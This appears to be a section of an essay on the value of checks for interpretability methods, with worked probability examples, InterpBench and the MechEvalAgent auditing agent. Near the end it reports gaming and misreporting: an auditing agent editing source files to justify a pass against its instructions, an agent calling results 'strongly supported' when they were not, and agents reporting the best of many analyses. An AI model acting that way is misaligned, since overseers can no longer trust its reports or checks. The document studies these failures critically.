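A calculation with invented numbers can still show what the value of a check depends on. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of holding up, and that 90% of sound methods and 30% of unsound ones pass a certain check. Out of 1,000 such methods, 300 are sound and 270 of those pass. Of the 700 unsound ones, 210 pass. The chance that a method holds up is then

270 / (270 + 210) ≈ 0.56 after a pass, and 30 / (30 + 490) ≈ 0.06 after a fail.

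Now suppose that investing in the method costs 10 and brings in 25 if it holds up. Someone who invests without checking can expect

0.3 × 25 − 10 = −2.5.

Someone who invests only after a pass does so 48% of the time and can expect

0.48 × (0.5625 × 25 − 10) = 1.95,

minus the cost of the check. The check is therefore worth at most 1.95. It would be wrong to add the 2.5 that blind investment loses, because a sensible person without the check would simply not invest. If the investment of 10 stands for a year of work, 1.95 is about ten weeks. Every check in the table takes far less.

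A check is only worth something if its result could change the decision. With these payoffs, investing makes sense when the chance of success is above 10/25, or 40%. If someone's initial estimate is below about 18%, even a pass leaves it under 40%, and if it is above about 82%, even a fail leaves it over 40%. The check wouldn't change either person's own investment decision, so it is most useful to people who are unsure.

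In this example, stopping unsound methods matters more than letting all the sound ones through. The check's value falls by 0.7 for every additional 10 percentage points of unsound methods that pass, and by 0.45 for every additional 10 points of sound methods that fail. If 58% of unsound methods pass, the check has no value. Judging saliency maps by eye may well have been that bad, since an edge detector's pictures look convincing too.

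The calculation leaves out some benefits. A failed method can turn out to be useful for something else, as probes did, and a published check helps everyone who was considering the same method. Counting these benefits would strengthen the case for spending time on a method, or at least on checking it.

### Several checks that share a weakness

A second check helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. The table assumes both checks have the same error rates as before and that the person invests only if the method passes both. A correlation of 0.5 here means that half the time the second check merely repeats the first result.

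| Correlation between the checks | Unsound methods that pass both | Chance of holding up after two passes | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.79 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.65 | 2.48 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.56 | 1.95 |

A second check adds 1.07 to the value if it is independent of the first, 0.53 if it is half-correlated with the first, and nothing if the two always agree.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper about false positives in AI-assisted science, give a formula for a similar problem. If n measurements all have correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

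n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten measurements are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2. The formula applies to normally distributed measurements, so for checks that end in a pass or a fail it is only a rough guide.

SAEs seem to have had this problem. Researchers commonly judged them by reconstruction, interpretability scores, probing with a few features and causal editing. The mildest of the partly random baselines came close to a fully trained SAE on all four measures. That baseline could still learn a good deal, but its results make four good scores less reassuring than their number suggests.

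Adding checks can even be harmful if a single failure is enough to reject a method. If a method must pass six independent checks, almost no unsound method gets through, but only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the sound ones do. The value before costs is 2.39, less than with two checks. Weighing the results together would be better. In this example, a pass multiplies the odds that a method is sound by 3 and a fail divides them by 7, so a method with five passes and one fail has about a 94% chance of holding up.

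### Choosing a suitable problem

Some methods look like poor investments before anyone tests them. Sam Marks's rule for choosing problems is that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary training methods if people can easily bring out a behaviour and recognise it. Ordinary machine learning is very good at turning examples and feedback into the desired behaviour. A team that can collect examples of sycophancy, for instance, can train against it, so it has little need for a sycophancy vector.

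Marks sees more promise where people can't judge a model's behaviour or can't get the right data. For example, a model may write code that cheats on a task in ways too subtle for reviewers to spot. Or, if all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital, and fixing the data might mean moving sick patients. Even in such cases, he advises people outside research to try getting better data first.

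The rule fits two of the five cases well. Prompting did better than steering, and ordinary probes did better than SAEs at recognising harmful requests, a task with plenty of labelled examples. But Marks proposed the rule after most of these results were available, so it partly describes them rather than predicting them. The Gemini probes don't contradict the rule, because Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and don't learn anything about the model from it.

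CCS shows the rule's limits. It was meant for questions whose answers people can't check, where Marks would recommend interpretability, and it still had problems. The rule can help an investor avoid problems that have an easier solution, but a method aimed at a suitable problem needs as much testing as any other.

### Planted answers and written predictions

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers for testing methods that look for circuits, the parts of a network that do a particular job. Each transformer was trained to use a circuit chosen in advance, so researchers can run a method on it and compare the circuit the method finds with the real one.

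The benchmark can distinguish between methods. ACDC, an automated method, was substantially better at finding the true circuits than two versions of an older method, Subnetwork Probing, but was statistically indistinguishable from a third method, which uses integrated gradients to estimate the importance of connections.

According to *InterpBench*, a method that can't find accurate circuits in these networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That is a reasonable presumption, since the networks are small and the circuits are known to exist, but a method could depend on some property of normally trained networks that the special training removes. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because large models may have backup pathways and other complications that these networks lack. The benchmark also defines circuits in terms of whole components such as attention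 heads, so testing SAEs would require a finer-grained version.

The study of hidden shortcuts suggests that such tests would be better if the people using the method weren't told what to look for. Concept-based explanations helped people only if they had been warned about the shortcut. A test in which everyone knows about the planted bug would not have revealed this limitation.

It also helps to write down a prediction before running a check, including the exact claim, the score that counts as a pass and the probability of reaching it. Otherwise it is easy to try another dataset or another layer when the first result is disappointing. Suppose a developer can run three independent versions of the check from the worked example and report the best. An unsound method then passes with probability

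1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

instead of 0.3. After such a pass, the chance that the method holds up is only 39%, just below the 40% that would justify investing. Two extra attempts have made the check worthless, and a reader who sees only the reported pass has no way to tell.

### Letting AI run the checks

AI agents can now do some of this work. MechEvalAgent, from *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), reads a research report, runs the accompanying code and fills in a checklist on whether the conclusions follow, whether the results repeat and whether they extend to new data or models. Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten by humans and 20 by AI agents.

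MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist items. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 they missed. The experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent usually took less than half an hour for AI-generated work and about an hour for human work. When MechEvalAgent did not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. In one project, an AI agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" a known circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the network's performance.

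The figures should be read with some caution because the three experts co-wrote the paper and only one of them looked at each project. Some of the 51 extra problems may also be minor, since the agent and the experts often disagreed about whether repeated code counted as a fault. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions, so the developers restricted its access to the files and tracked changes to them.

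Failing an item on the checklist also means little, because more than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem. If 30% of all the projects were sound, finding a problem in one would lower its chance of being sound to no lower than 22%, even if every project without a problem were sound. An investor should look at which items failed, since a missing package is easy to fix, but a circuit that matters less than random components is a reason not to invest.

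Rerunning code would probably not have given much warning about the five methods, because the numbers were mostly right and the errors were in what people concluded from them. An automated checker would have needed an instruction or a checklist item to add the missing comparison, such as an untrained network or a prompt. Since the checks already took little effort, including those comparisons would probably help more than making the checks faster.

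Cheap analysis also has a downside. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI makes it easy to produce convincing results when there is nothing to find. They suppose that a single analysis has a 2% chance of doing this. An AI agent that runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best one then has a

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

chance of a convincing false result, and with 35 analyses the chance is about half. If a true effect looks convincing 90% of the time, one convincing result from a single analysis multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 45. The best of 20 multiplies them by only 2.7.

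Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is standard, and their main example is the reconstruction of images from brain scans. But their warning also applies to interpretability, because agents can search through many layers, features and prompts. Their remedy is to run the entire procedure, including the step that picks the best result, on a case where the target is absent. An interpretability team could give the same agent 20 randomised networks, without telling it that they are randomised, and count how many "discoveries" it makes. If it reports discoveries in one in six of them, its discoveries in the real network deserve much less confidence than its reports suggest.

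They also warn against training a system on the test used to judge it. If developers reward research agents for passing MechEvalAgent, the agents may learn to satisfy its checklist instead of doing better research, and a pass will be weaker evidence of good research than it was in 2026. Teams could guard against this by keeping some planted-answer networks secret and replacing them regularly.
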